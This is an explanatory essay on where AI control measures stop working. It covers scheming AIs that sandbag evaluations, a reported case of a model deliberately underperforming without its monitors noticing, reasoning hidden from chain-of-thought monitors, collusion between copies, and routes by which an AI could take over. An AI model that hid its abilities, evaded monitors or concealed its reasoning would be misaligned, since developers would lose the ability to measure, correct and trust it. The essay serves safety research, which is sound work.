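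Control weakens as an AI gets better at planning against a particular set of safety measures. An AI could beat every individual expert at this and still fall short of a team of experts with months to work. But many copies of the AI can run at once, and 10,000 copies that each spent a day on the problem would do about 27 years of thinking in total. How much this helped a scheming AI would depend on whether the copies could think about the problem unnoticed, share what they learned and remember it. Greenblatt and Shlegeris say their case for evaluations assumes that AIs can't secretly build up knowledge about how to take power. If AIs can, people may be testing their safety measures against plans that are years behind the AIs' own.

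The team also has to find out whether the AI could carry out the plans. A schemer has a reason to do badly on such tests, so that people think it is harmless. The usual answer is to train the AI on the relevant task until it performs as well as it can. This works best on short tasks with clear results, because the developer can run many of them. For a task that takes weeks, the developer may have too few examples to make a schemer try its hardest, which would leave its real ability unknown. This problem grows as AIs become able to do longer tasks.

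Some recent evidence suggests that an AI could hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade the company's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. This does not show that Astra underperforms deliberately when it isn't pushed to. Overall, OpenAI found Astra less likely to violate safety restrictions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

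Greenblatt and Shlegeris estimate that if a control evaluation found a less than 1% chance of a scheming AI causing a catastrophe, the actual risk from a scheming AI would be 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself could be wrong. On these figures, errors in the evaluation account for at least four-fifths of the risk. The figures are guesses from 2024 about the first transformatively useful AIs, and the risk would presumably be higher for stronger AIs.

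### Reasoning that leaves no text

Today's overseers benefit greatly from AIs doing much of their thinking in writing, which a monitor can read. A language model produces one token at a time, running once through its layers of computation for each. The work it does within this "forward pass" leaves no text, but to solve a hard problem it usually has to write down intermediate steps and read them back. Researchers call this written reasoning the "chain of thought" (CoT).

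If AIs could reason at length without writing, Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect that monitors would have less to go on, developers would find it harder to measure what an AI can do, and the test team could no longer rule out that the AI had thought of a better plan than theirs. Opaque reasoning would therefore make several of the other mechanisms worse. The pair think it would be virtually impossible to prevent AIs from cooperating if they could also send each other messages that people can't read.

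Greenblatt and Shlegeris estimated how much opaque reasoning is too much. They guessed that one forward pass of GPT-4 was like a few seconds of human thought, though with very good instincts and broad knowledge. Transformatively useful AI might need the equivalent of several months. They thought control could still be workable at about three months, if AIs learn from reasonably few examples, but not at 1,000 years. These two figures differ by a factor of 4,000, so the limit could fall anywhere in a wide range.

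Measurements so far are at the short end of this range. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (December 2025), Greenblatt had models answer easy maths problems immediately, then estimated how long a person would take to solve problems that a model gets right half the time. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was about 3.5 minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every nine months.

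Three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. Reaching that from 3.5 minutes would take 13 doublings, or nearly ten years at this rate. But that is a very long extrapolation, and the starting point is uncertain because an AI estimated how long the problems would take people. Planning around safety measures also differs from solving a short maths problem in one's head, because it requires an AI to keep track of its situation and guess what other people will do. A developer therefore can't use the result to determine how elaborate a plan a real AI could form unseen.

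A related experiment suggests that even an AI's text can be less informative than it looks. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, also from December 2025, added meaningless text, such as a row of numbers, before Opus 4.5 had to answer. Its accuracy on fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51%. Earlier work had found that models released before 2024 got no benefit from such text. The gain is small, but a monitor reading the numbers would learn nothing about the extra computation.

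More recently, monitoring seems to have become much harder with a single model, OpenAI's Astra. Its system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's written reasoning. OpenAI says Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) adds that the model has become much better at doing things without any written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides encoded reasoning in ordinary text, so the danger may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

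Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people told the model to avoid the monitors. It shows that monitoring is a weaker safeguard against an AI that tries to get around it, which is the case that matters for control. It doesn't show how many minutes or hours of planning Astra can do unseen, so it can't be used to place the model on the scale from seconds to 1,000 years.

People disagree about why Astra is harder to monitor. Press reports just before its release said that OpenAI had given it a "looped" design, in which the model runs through some of the same layers more than once before writing each token. This would allow more reasoning between tokens. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote on X that monitoring might well get harder, but for reasons that don't depend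 on such design changes. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with the looped design being a significant part of it.

Redwood Research's document proposes a way to measure how much opaque reasoning a design allows. It counts the longest chain of computing steps between one piece of readable text and the next. For a standard language model, this depth is roughly

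```
layers × (4 log₂(width) + log₂(context length) + 17)
```

where the width is how many numbers the model uses internally to represent each token, and the context length is how many tokens it can take in. A model with 100 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling its width adds only 400 steps, which is why making a model bigger in the ordinary way adds little depth. Redwood Research knows of no open-source model reasoning in text with a depth above 17,000.

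A different design could change this quickly. If the same model fed its internal state back to itself 1,000 times before writing anything, its depth would be 8.6 million. A looped model's depth falls between the two, depending on the number of loops.

Pachocki said that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from September 2026, describes this as reassuring, since it would mean that Astra still has to write down its reasoning to solve complex tasks. But Redwood Research notes that even a doubling through loops would equal years of growth in ordinary models. Greenblatt worries that the number of loops could be adjustable, and that OpenAI has set it low for now and could easily raise it.

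It isn't clear that adding more loops would be worthwhile. According to the September post, academics have trained a small looped model with as many as 32 loops, but their largest looped model uses only two. If more loops don't help large models much, competition won't push companies to add them. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra is similar enough to the academic models for this evidence to apply to it.

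Depth also has limits as a measure. It measures how long a chain of steps a model could take without writing, but not what the model can do with those steps. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher quoted in the post, asked experts on computational complexity, and their shared view so far was that a limit on depth has to be very low to rule much out. Depth also doesn't account for training that makes written reasoning harder to read, so monitoring could get worse while depth stayed the same.

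Overseers also need readable reasoning after an incident, because catching an AI is less useful to its developer if nobody can find out what the AI was trying to do. Greenblatt led an outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a 2026 hack involving AI agents. In an X post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, Greenblatt wrote that the investigation would have been "greatly undermined" without the written reasoning.

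OpenAI expects to rely less on chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring. Pachocki has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", though preserving it remains one of the company's research goals.

### Work that nobody can understand

So far the difficulty has been that people lack time, help or information. At some level of capability, having all three would no longer be enough to understand an AI's output. Greenblatt and Shlegeris call an output "highly inscrutable" if a team of people can't understand how or why it works even with good tools and several months or so to study it.

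Greenblatt and Shlegeris give the example of protein design. A developer trains a general-purpose AI on a lot of biological data, and it learns to write down useful new proteins directly, without intermediate tests or any reasoning that people can follow. The first proteins work well in the laboratory. But if the AI might be a schemer, the developer has no good way to tell whether something terrible would happen once the proteins were widely used. Greenblatt and Shlegeris admit that control can't solve this case unless the AI does the work in a more understandable way. The developer could, for example, build a separate tool that only designs proteins and have the general AI use it as a human scientist would.

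In this example, everybody at least knows that they don't understand the protein. It would be worse if an output looked ordinary but had an effect nobody could foresee. The AI might also do something that people could understand once they saw it, but that no team would have thought of even with months to try. The test team would then leave the most dangerous plan out of its evaluation.

In most fields, such as Go, an AI can be far better than humans without threatening anyone. Greenblatt and Shlegeris worried about AIs that are wildly superhuman at hacking, persuasion, or manipulating scientific results or arguments. They nonetheless expected that the first transformatively useful AIs would not be. An AI that was wildly superhuman at everything would have become useful long before, so the remaining concern is an AI that is wildly superhuman at one of these dangerous skills but only expert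 at research. They thought this unlikely unless the developer trained it much more heavily on the dangerous skill, since such skills tend to improve along with general ability.

One objection is that language models learn from so much human conversation that they might become very good at persuasion before they are good at science. Greenblatt and Shlegeris replied that evolution has probably also made humans better at resisting persuasion than at doing science. If so, AIs would have to exceed human ability by more to persuade people of arbitrary claims than to outdo them at research. Models in 2024 didn't seem especially persuasive relative to their scientific ability. The two acknowledged that they had few data points, and called this one of their main uncertainties about whether control would work.

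Hacking, one of the areas they worried about, has since become the clearest test of their argument. OpenAI classes Astra as its first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That is a very high level of skill, but it doesn't show that the results are inscrutable. Security experts might well understand a flaw within a week of seeing it, even if they would never have found it themselves.

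Control may also weaken well before the AI's outputs become impossible to understand. Greenblatt and Shlegeris note that outputs that are quite hard to understand make matters considerably worse. If an honest review of one design takes a week, one team can review about 50 designs a year, however many the AI produces.

### Which failures would a developer notice?

Greenblatt sorts the reasons control could fail into five groups. One, that a company lacks the will or competence to do control properly, has little to do with the AI's capability. The table covers the other four and divides the second, failures of auditing, into its parts.

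| Reason | What goes wrong | Would the developer notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Training needs too many examples | A schemer holds back on long tasks, and the developer can't train it to do its best | Perhaps not: the AI seems less capable than it is |
| Auditing: poor work | Reviewers accept work that looks good and isn't | Probably: evaluations show that the AI gives too little useful work |
| Auditing: many small harms | Harmful actions get past reviewers and add up to a catastrophe | Probably, in most cases |
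| Auditing: hidden knowledge | As a special case of small harms, AIs build up knowledge of how to take power that people lack | Perhaps not: the test team's plans are too weak |
| Auditing: one decisive action | Reviewers look at a catastrophic action and approve it | Probably: the test team can show that it gets through |
| Concentrated harm | A careful review would detect the action, but the AI acts before it happens or in one of the few places it doesn't cover | Probably: the test team can show this too |
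| Catching the AI doesn't help enough | The developer finds evidence of scheming but can't do much with it | Yes, after the first catch |

When control weakens in ways a developer would probably notice, the evaluation still gives accurate results. The human team can submit bad work of its own and see whether the reviewers detect it. If they don't, the developer has been warned that it must add more checks, give the AI less to do, or stop using it for that job. Each option means getting less useful work from the AI.

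A misleading evaluation gives no such warning. If the AI hides its ability, its test results look like those of a weaker AI. If it knows of plans the team has never imagined, the team can defeat every plan on its own list and report that the AI is safe to use. In both cases, the developer may then give the AI more access and more important work because the results seem to justify it.

Greenblatt thinks people might still be able to recognise that they were in this situation, even if they could no longer measure the risk. For example, if an AI did very well on hour-long tasks but surprisingly badly on week-long ones, its developer would have a reason to doubt the results of the longer tests. The developer could then treat the AI as more capable than those results suggest, but would have to guess by how much.

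## Where did control's proponents first put the limit?

Greenblatt and Shlegeris first described the limit by the kind of skill an AI has and gave no multiple of research speed. In their 2024 case for AI control, written for Redwood Research, they expected control to fail against an AI that is "qualitatively wildly superhuman" at something dangerous, such as hacking or persuasion. They also expected AIs to become transformatively useful before reaching that level.

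Their argument has four steps.

1. An AI that speeds up R&D and some other tasks by a large factor, "perhaps 30x", would be transformatively useful.
2. The same AI could probably cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures.
3. It probably wouldn't be qualitatively wildly superhuman at a dangerous skill.
4. Without such a skill, it probably couldn't get past the control measures of a careful company.

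The argument about the limit depends mostly on the last two steps, since nobody would need to control an AI that wasn't dangerous. Greenblatt and Shlegeris gave detailed reasons for expecting the AI to have no wildly superhuman skills, but found it harder to explain why an AI without such skills would fail.

### What the 30x figure means

Greenblatt and Shlegeris expected control still to work on an AI that speeds up research by 30x. That figure was their guess at how much an AI would have to speed up research before it could greatly reduce the risk from later AIs, not an estimate of where control stops working. They also mention an AI that speeds up R&D by 3,000x, but they say only that more powerful AIs might be much more dangerous and wouldn't save much calendar time, since people need time to set up safety measures.

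The figure also refers to R&D as a whole. In their example, a 30x AI lets a company do 30 years of research in one year. That is a much larger speedup than 30x on the scale of labour acceleration that Greenblatt introduced later. If his 2026 formula held that far, making software research 30 times as fast would require making labour nearly 500 times as fast, which is well outside the range where he trusts the formula.

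But Greenblatt and Shlegeris also wrote that AIs about as capable as top human scientists would probably be useful enough, as long as they were cheap and fast. Greenblatt told Filan that AIs somewhat less clever than humans could be really useful for the same reason. These descriptions probably reflect what the two had in mind better than the number does.

### What counts as wildly superhuman

An AI is qualitatively wildly superhuman at something if it can produce work that a human team with good tools and perhaps months to work couldn't understand, or couldn't have come up with. Beating a single expert who has an afternoon isn't enough. A top-human-expert-dominating AI might fall short of this standard, because a team with enough time could still follow what it did.

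Speed and quantity alone don't count either. A program that searches through millions of possible moves in a game may choose better moves than any person would, but people might still be able to judge each position it looks at and understand how it picks the next one. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think developers can manage this kind of superhuman performance as long as people properly understand each step. Overseers still have to cope with the volume of work, but that is a different problem from being unable to understand it.

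The number of dangerous domains matters to their case, and they list only a few: hacking, persuasion, and manipulating scientific results or conceptual arguments. If hundreds of unrelated skills could each defeat control, an AI would probably excel at one of them by chance. They expected an AI's performance on different realistic tasks within each domain to mostly rise and fall together, so developers would have only a few broad abilities to watch.

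An AI that reached this level in one of these domains would probably defeat both the control measures and their evaluation. Greenblatt and Shlegeris hadn't fully ruled out that clever methods could control some generally superhuman systems, but they thought this quite unlikely, and their argument didn't depend on it.

Greenblatt told Filan that control depends on the AI being unable to take actions that look fine to people, even after a long and detailed review, but have unrelated consequences that are extremely hard to predict. He thought control could work for AIs that are broadly similar to humans, perhaps somewhat smarter in some areas and weaker in others.

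### Does useful work require dangerous skill?

Greenblatt and Shlegeris gave two reasons for expecting useful AI to arrive before wildly superhuman hackers and persuaders. One was that the most useful tasks don't require such skill. They took their list of tasks from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI strategy, who had imagined what an AI company could do with a great deal of AI labour:

- make stronger AIs safe
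- find and repair security holes
- put safe AIs to work throughout the economy, so that a hostile one would face competition
- detect hostile AIs
- help to enforce agreements about AI
- advise on the overall situation.

People already do most of these kinds of work. An AI could transform that work by being fast, cheap and available in huge numbers, without ever producing an idea that a good human team couldn't follow. This argument is convincing for most of the list.

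Security is a more awkward case, because finding holes in software is a large part of hacking, which is one of the dangerous domains. A company that trains its AI heavily to find and repair those holes is also training it to hack. Greenblatt and Shlegeris can reply that security work doesn't require wildly superhuman skill, but a company might keep training its AI after it was good enough for that work.

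Strategic advice is another exception, because an AI could give harmful advice without superhuman skill. By 2026, Greenblatt doubted that control could work for this task. So the kind of AI he and Shlegeris described might be controllable for most but not all of Karnofsky's list.

They also considered the possibility that developers can't get human-level work out of any AI until it is capable of far more. For example, ordinary training might fail to bring out an AI's great abilities, so a company could believe it was using a good human-level researcher when it had something much more dangerous. They thought this unlikely, because developers could probably get human-level performance from an earlier AI by training it first on high-quality examples of human work and then with some trial and error.

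### Do dangerous skills rise with general ability?

The other reason was that an AI's dangerous skills should improve roughly in step with its general ability. To show how this could fail, Greenblatt and Shlegeris imagined that the only large body of training text was chat logs of people trying to extort and manipulate one another. An AI could learn a lot about the world from these logs, but it might become very good at extortion well before it was useful as a scientist.

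Real training data is much more varied. If AIs learn mainly by trial and error instead, developers can probably find tasks that teach general competence without teaching dangerous skills much faster. Greenblatt and Shlegeris also estimated perhaps a 30–40% chance that a large part of the first transformatively useful AIs' ability would come from imitating how humans think, which would tend to give AIs a human-like mix of strengths and weaknesses. But that still left it more likely than not that their ability would come mostly from elsewhere, so imitation couldn't be the main reason for confidence.

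Some people objected that a model which had read most of the world's code would know of serious security flaws as soon as it could program well. Greenblatt and Shlegeris weren't persuaded that a human-level programmer would automatically notice such flaws. They also suggested that a company could write new software and keep most of its AIs from reading the code, though this wouldn't help with flaws in hardware. Current systems offer a test of whether hacking skill keeps pace with general ability.

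The LessWrong post *On requiring very good capability evaluations* disputes the claim about dangerous skills, arguing that people have a poor idea of what models are already good at. It gives persuasion as an example. The critic thought models at the time were roughly superhuman at inferring things about a text's author, which seems extremely useful for persuading that person. The critic didn't claim to know that dangerous skills would run ahead, only that there was no strong reason yet to believe they wouldn't.

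A commenter replying under the post, evidently Greenblatt or Shlegeris, doubted that models understood authors better than the authors' colleagues did, and added that even a colleague's understanding isn't enough for superhuman persuasion. The commenter estimated a 10–20% chance that an early transformatively useful AI would have a capability that was totally unlike anything humans would think of and that the company's defences wouldn't cover.

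This guess is the closest thing to a published probability that their expectation about wildly superhuman skill is wrong. According to the reply, there would quite likely be good warning signs. Still, a one in ten chance of missing the decisive danger is large for a method meant to prevent catastrophe.

Another commenter pointed out that an AI would only need one strategy that works in one dangerous situation, not better persuasion skills than people in general. That strategy might depend on understanding a single thing about somebody unusually well. This is a good objection to the argument from general ability, because one narrow skill could be far ahead of the rest even if an AI's skills usually improve together.

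A gap in the defences doesn't automatically mean that the AI gets through, however. The same reply imagined N equally good plans, of which the company can stop all but one. If the AI doesn't know which plan would work and gets only one try, the chance of catching it is

```
(N − 1) / N
```

With 20 plans, this is 95%. But the calculation assumes the AI has to choose blindly. An AI that could work out where the gap was would do much better, so the protection weakens if the AI knows more about the measures than the company thinks.

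### Could an AI become uncontrollable without warning?

An AI's skills could also improve at roughly the same rate for years before one suddenly jumps ahead. Filan noted that language models sometimes become good at things like writing limericks while their developers are only training them to predict text. If the same thing happened with hacking, a company could have good control over one model but not the next, even if the new model sped up research little more than the old one did.

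Greenblatt called this one of his top five concerns about control. He agreed that AIs sometimes improve sharply, but he hadn't seen many cases where one suddenly gained an ability that was both useful for important real-world tasks and very different from the human pattern of strengths. Shlegeris added that only a few extreme abilities would be disastrous if they appeared by surprise. One example is writing an attack on a previously unknown flaw in a major operating system at the first attempt, in code that doesn't look odd to the model checking it. Models in 2024 would have needed a very large jump in ability to do this.

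Greenblatt also doubted that an AI could make this jump in hacking alone. There isn't much text about unknown flaws to learn from, so he thought an AI would most likely get there through a very good general understanding of code. An AI with a massively superhuman understanding of code would have been very useful at some earlier point.

The discussion of *On requiring very good capability evaluations* includes a set of tests in which GPT-4 succeeded at hacking websites 73% of the time and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, only 7%. One commenter objected that the attacks were fairly simple and worked mostly on old, badly designed sites. The result still shows that a dangerous skill can go from rare to frequent success between one model and the next, which gives a company little time to change its safety measures. It doesn't show that hacking improved faster than general ability, because GPT-4 was also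 better than GPT-3.5 at most other things.

Persuasion seemed less likely to improve suddenly. Greenblatt thought of it as many different skills combined, though he allowed that it might improve faster than other abilities. He expected that a company could probably control an AI as persuasive as the best human manipulators, with some difficulty. Shlegeris proposed training models on related tasks, such as predicting which of two messages is more likely to get a particular result. He thought developers should worry if a model became far better than people at these tasks. He thought no model had reached this point yet, but he based that partly on his own conversations with GPT-4.

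### If the AI is no better than a good human team

Even if none of this happens, and the AI's dangerous skills stay within reach of a human team, it might still get past the control measures. Greenblatt and Shlegeris were optimistic that it wouldn't, but admitted that this part of their case was harder to justify briefly. For every control technique they had thought of, there were conditions under which an AI could defeat it. Their optimism came mostly from "thinking through a whole lot of different cases" and finding that an AI would have great trouble getting around all the techniques a careful company could afford.

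To give some intuition for this, they described the situation of a scheming AI inside such a company:

- It can't be sure that anything it sees is real, or what the date is.
- Excellent opportunities to misbehave are almost always tests, because the company creates vast numbers of fake ones and real ones are rare.
- Training may have changed its aims or habits without its knowledge.
- It doesn't know which other AIs would join it, and copies that settle on different plans may all fail.

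These difficulties make it plausible that an AI of human ability would struggle. But listing them doesn't establish how often the AI would fail, and readers who haven't thought through the same cases can't check the judgement. Some of the difficulties may also shrink. Greenblatt told Filan there was about a 60% chance that AIs would come to do much more reasoning that people can't read than they did in 2024, though he thought control could probably still work.

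In the same interview, Shlegeris compared AIs to a company's huge, cheap, fast workforce of humans who might all be hostile. Their labour would be very valuable, and they could be very dangerous, since humans have carried out every takeover so far. But the company could watch everything they did on its computers, and they could never go home and make plans with their friends. Shlegeris said that the comparison was "not a valid argument at all" by itself, but he thought its core still applied after he went through how AIs differ from people.

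He explained one of the most important differences in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Probably fewer than 1% of Google's employees are spies, so if one employee proposes something risky, a colleague who reviews it is almost certainly honest. If 1% were spies, spread at random, the chance that both are spies would be one in 10,000. But copies of the same AI are probably either all scheming or all not, so if there is a 20% chance that the AI schemes, there is about a 20% chance that both the copy doing the work and the copy reviewing it are schemers.

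This is why trusted AIs matter so much to the 2024 case. Greenblatt and Shlegeris said they would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were carefully colluding against its developers. So their estimate of where control fails depends both on the stronger model's abilities and on having a reasonably capable model that developers trust.

The limit also depends on how much effort a company puts into control. Shlegeris guessed that a company which put as much effort into it as Google puts into security and reliability could probably get a huge amount of work from really powerful AIs at relatively little risk. By the time he spoke to Wiblin, he thought people knew of about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, that would remove most of the problem even with AIs able to replace AI researchers. But he had also become much more pessimistic about how many of these measures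 companies would have the time or willingness to carry out. Companies might therefore lose control of AIs that they could have handled with more care.

### Human-level AIs and the chance of scheming

By October 2024, Shlegeris was distinguishing three levels of capability. In *AI Control* (2024), a talk to other researchers, he gave a probability that AIs at each level would be scheming.

| Capability | Chance of scheming | How much he expected control to help |
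|---|---|---|
| Speeds up AI R&D tenfold | 20% | He considered these AIs "not that scary" and put little effort into them |
| Makes top humans obsolete at all tasks | 35% | Substantially; these were his main target |
| Six orders of magnitude more effective compute than that | 55% | Basically not at all |

Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips, so the last row describes an AI trained with the equivalent of a million times as much compute as the AI in the row above. The percentages are about what the AIs would want, so Shlegeris's 20% for an AI that speeds up research tenfold is not the chance that control would fail against it. He described this level both as ten times the speed of AI R&D and as ten times the speed of its labour. Under Greenblatt's original conversion, the second would make overall progress only about three times as fast.

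In the talk, Shlegeris put the limit somewhere between AIs that make top experts obsolete and AIs with a million times more effective compute, and he didn't narrow it further. For AIs at the lower end, he thought a company could cut the risk from scheming by a factor of ten with about as much trouble as it takes to be "pretty secure" against human attackers.

Even then, some risk would remain. He and Greenblatt had estimated that a schemer that seemed safe in a control evaluation would still have a 5–20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Multiplied by a 35% chance of scheming, this gives an overall risk of about 2–7%. Greenblatt had given Filan a similar figure, about 5%, for the whole period in which companies use AIs of roughly this power, assuming that they have control and have seen no evidence of serious misalignment. So when the two called such AIs controllable, they meant that control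 would greatly reduce the danger. A cautious person could conclude from the same figures that control wasn't sufficient.

Shlegeris told Wiblin that he focused on an "intermediate zone", where AIs could cause a catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures, but countermeasures might still prevent one. He imagined a company in about 2028 with 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest AI, each running 16 times as fast as a human. Together the copies would do as much thinking as 1.6 million people, or 1,600 for every human researcher. When he spoke of roughly human-level AI, he meant how well each copy thinks, not how much work the copies would do together.

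In *AI Control Safety Cases*, Korbak (2025) presented five levels, worked out with Shlegeris and others, that run from today's models to superintelligent schemers. Without research breakthroughs, nobody could make a convincing safety case based on control for those schemers. Korbak defined superintelligent AIs as roughly dominating all human experts in every cognitive domain. This sounds much like the AIs "capable of obsoleting top human experts" that Shlegeris, five months earlier, had hoped to control. An AI can make an expert obsolete by being slightly better and much cheaper, while still doing work that a team can easily understand. Dominating every expert could mean the same thing, or it could mean being so far ahead that no team could keep up.

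## Does control last until AI can take over safety research?

In 2024, Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted control to last until AIs were useful enough to reduce the risk from later AIs. By 2026, Greenblatt was asking whether it would last until AIs could take over safety research entirely. He and Thomas Larsen discuss this in an alignment roadmap, one of the supplements to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. The roadmap mostly deals with a world where nobody has agreed to a delay and a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its rivals. Most of the plan is about how the company should use that lead.

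The plan normally ends in "handoff", also called "deference". From then on, AIs do nearly all of the safety research and strategy, and humans no longer check the work.

### Max-C and Min-H

Greenblatt and Larsen compare Max-C, the highest capability at which control remains effective, with Min-H, the lowest level of general capability at which handoff could work if the AI were also aligned. An AI at Min-H can at least automate AI R&D and ongoing technical safety work. Its developer may still have to improve a few specific skills before handoff, but only in ways that don't raise its general capability.

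Min-H describes only what an AI can do. A scheming AI can reach Min-H, and handing off to it would be a disaster.

If Max-C is above Min-H, a company can stop at Min-H, keep its AI under control while it works out whether the AI is aligned, and then hand safety research over to it. If Max-C is below Min-H, control stops being sufficient before any AI is capable enough to take over the research, so between those two levels the company has to rely on its AIs not to scheme.

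Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to be above Min-H, but they say this is uncertain and describe the whole roadmap as a very rough draft. Nobody has measured either level. Larsen's 80% confidence interval for the AI R&D speedup at Min-H runs from 5x to 100x, and he calls even that "pretty uncertain". Someone who summarized the roadmap guessed a little higher, with a median of about 40x. These figures probably refer to labour acceleration, since the roadmap uses that measure for its other milestones.

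There is no matching figure for Max-C. The closest is the roadmap's assumption, used to divide up research effort, that control is "basically working" somewhat after AIs become superhuman coders, a level it puts at 15x. This is a planning scenario, not a forecast, and even in this scenario control may have fallen behind for a while. Since Min-H could be well below 15x or several times above it, these numbers aren't enough to determine which threshold comes first.

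### Why Min-H could be very high

Min-H depends heavily on which skills AIs acquire first. Safety research may lag behind other skills because its results are harder to measure, especially when the work is conceptual. For example, somebody has to judge whether an argument that a future AI will be safe is sound, and an AI can write a convincing argument that isn't. If AIs stay poor at conceptual safety work while improving at everything else, they could be speeding up AI R&D enormously before anyone could sensibly hand safety research over to them.

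The roadmap includes a rough estimate of how far safety research lags behind:

```
safety research speed-up  =  (AI R&D speed-up)^0.6
```

This gives a safety speedup of 1.9x when AI R&D is sped up 3x, 5.1x at 15x, and 16x at 100x. The 16x figure is probably too high, because in the roadmap's forecast safety research falls slightly further behind once AIs are superhuman coders.

Min-H could also exceed Max-C for a more serious reason. In their February 2026 piece on deference for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Julian Stastny consider whether handoff requires an AI that learns from limited experience as efficiently as a top human expert. This is plausible because conceptual research offers little data. But an AI that learned that efficiently could also train on far more experience than a human gets in a lifetime, and would probably become very superhuman in most fields. The first AI fit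 for handoff might then already be too capable to control.

Greenblatt and Stastny guess that handoff doesn't require human-level learning, because AIs can make up for slower learning with more data and other advantages. They aren't confident, and they say the possibility that it does makes deference look substantially less attractive.

A company can also try to lower Min-H by training its AIs specifically in forecasting, strategy and conceptual research. One proposal is to give an AI only the knowledge available at some earlier date and see whether it can rediscover what people worked out later. If the training works, the company can hand off to an AI with less general ability, and so with less ability to scheme. But the training is also capabilities research, and rivals could copy it. Better strategic thinking may also help the AI plan against its overseers, though the training is still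 worthwhile if it improves research more than scheming.

### Why pause at Min-H?

Greenblatt and Larsen would normally have the company keep improving its AIs until they reach Min-H, then stop and use most of its lead there. In *Against SURA* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander explains the basic reason for waiting, which is that a company that uses its lead at the last moment can do alignment research with very advanced AIs.

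Under the formula above, a six-month pause yields just under a year's worth of safety research if AIs are speeding up AI R&D by 3x, and about 2.5 years' worth at 15x. At 100x it would yield nearly eight years' worth, if the formula still held. A later pause also lets researchers study AIs much more like the ones they intend to hand off to.

The argument for waiting until Min-H to pause assumes that control keeps the danger fairly low until then. The reason to stop there is that the AIs could now do all the relevant work, so further scaling would add unnecessary danger. The company shouldn't use up its whole lead on the pause, because the AIs will need time after handoff to make their successors safe and deal with rivals. Greenblatt and Stastny guess that if the handoff starts well, the AIs have a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with a small or moderate lead, such as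 a month.

If control doesn't reach Min-H, a company could instead stop when the next, smarter AI might be uncontrollable. Greenblatt and Larsen list this possibility as a reason to slow down earlier, but they think a company with only a few months' lead would probably reduce the overall risk by accepting some danger of losing control to have more time for work on a safe handoff. So they don't treat Max-C as a line the company must never cross. A company that stopped well short of Min-H would use up its lead working with weaker AIs, and a less careful rival might overtake it before it was ready to hand off.

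They also discuss the more extreme option of giving up control before Min-H, hoping that the AIs aren't scheming, and using the resources saved to prepare for handoff. This could make sense if scheming looks unlikely at that capability level, or if the situation is desperate.

Two other circumstances favour slowing down earlier. A company with an unusually large lead can pause before Min-H and still have enough time left when it gets there. If a company's rivals progress mainly by stealing its models and methods, it loses little by slowing down, because the rivals slow down as well.

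Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to follow the plan. They think companies will probably scale past both thresholds too quickly and delay a deliberate handoff because they want to keep humans involved. Humans would then lose track of what was happening, and the company would have handed off without deciding to, possibly to an AI that nobody had tested for the role. They say that even if a company follows the plan, the most likely outcome is arguably still that misaligned AIs take over.

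### Human understanding as the bottleneck

If control works well past Min-H, the company could build smarter AIs, keep them under control, and have them do more safety research before handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt this would help much, because humans would have to understand the research to be sure it was correct, and the AIs would have to wait until they did.

A simple model shows how strong this limit could be. Let S be how many times faster than humans the AIs do the research. Let h be the time humans need to understand a piece of work, as a share of the time they would have needed to do it themselves. If the AIs wait for the humans after each piece, then

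```
overall speed-up  =  1 / (h + 1/S)
```

If humans need a tenth as long to understand a result as to produce it, AIs that work 30 times as fast as humans speed up the research by 7.5x, and AIs that work 500 times as fast speed it up by 9.8x. The speedup stays below 10x however fast the AIs are. A 100x speedup would require humans to understand results in less than 1% of the time they would need to produce them.

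The model is too pessimistic for some tasks. If a reliable test can check a program the AIs write, humans may not need to understand how it works. Humans can also check a sample of routine work, or have AIs argue both sides of a question to make it easier to judge. In such cases, smarter AIs under control might do a lot more for safety. Greenblatt and Larsen say a company should go beyond Min-H if the AIs' ability turns out to be the bottleneck.

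For conceptual research, the model may be about right. Someone judging a new theory of how AIs acquire their aims has to learn the theory, look for hidden assumptions, and develop some intuition for when it fails. That can take almost as long as developing the theory, in which case h is close to 1 and there is hardly any speedup.

This also makes Max-C harder to place, since a single AI might be below it for programming and above it for conceptual research. Greenblatt and Larsen expect Max-C to be above Min-H. This is therefore more convincing as a claim that control could still prevent a catastrophe at Min-H than as a claim that humans could still get all the safety research they need from a controlled AI. If they could, they would have much less reason to hand off.

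### The case for handing off early

Greenblatt and Stastny assume, without arguing for it, that control becomes infeasible once AIs are capable enough. As an exception, they note in a footnote that people might use somewhat weaker, aligned AIs to control stronger ones. Nobody would control the weaker AIs. This could extend control to AIs that humans couldn't control by themselves, but only after somebody had built an aligned AI capable of overseeing them.

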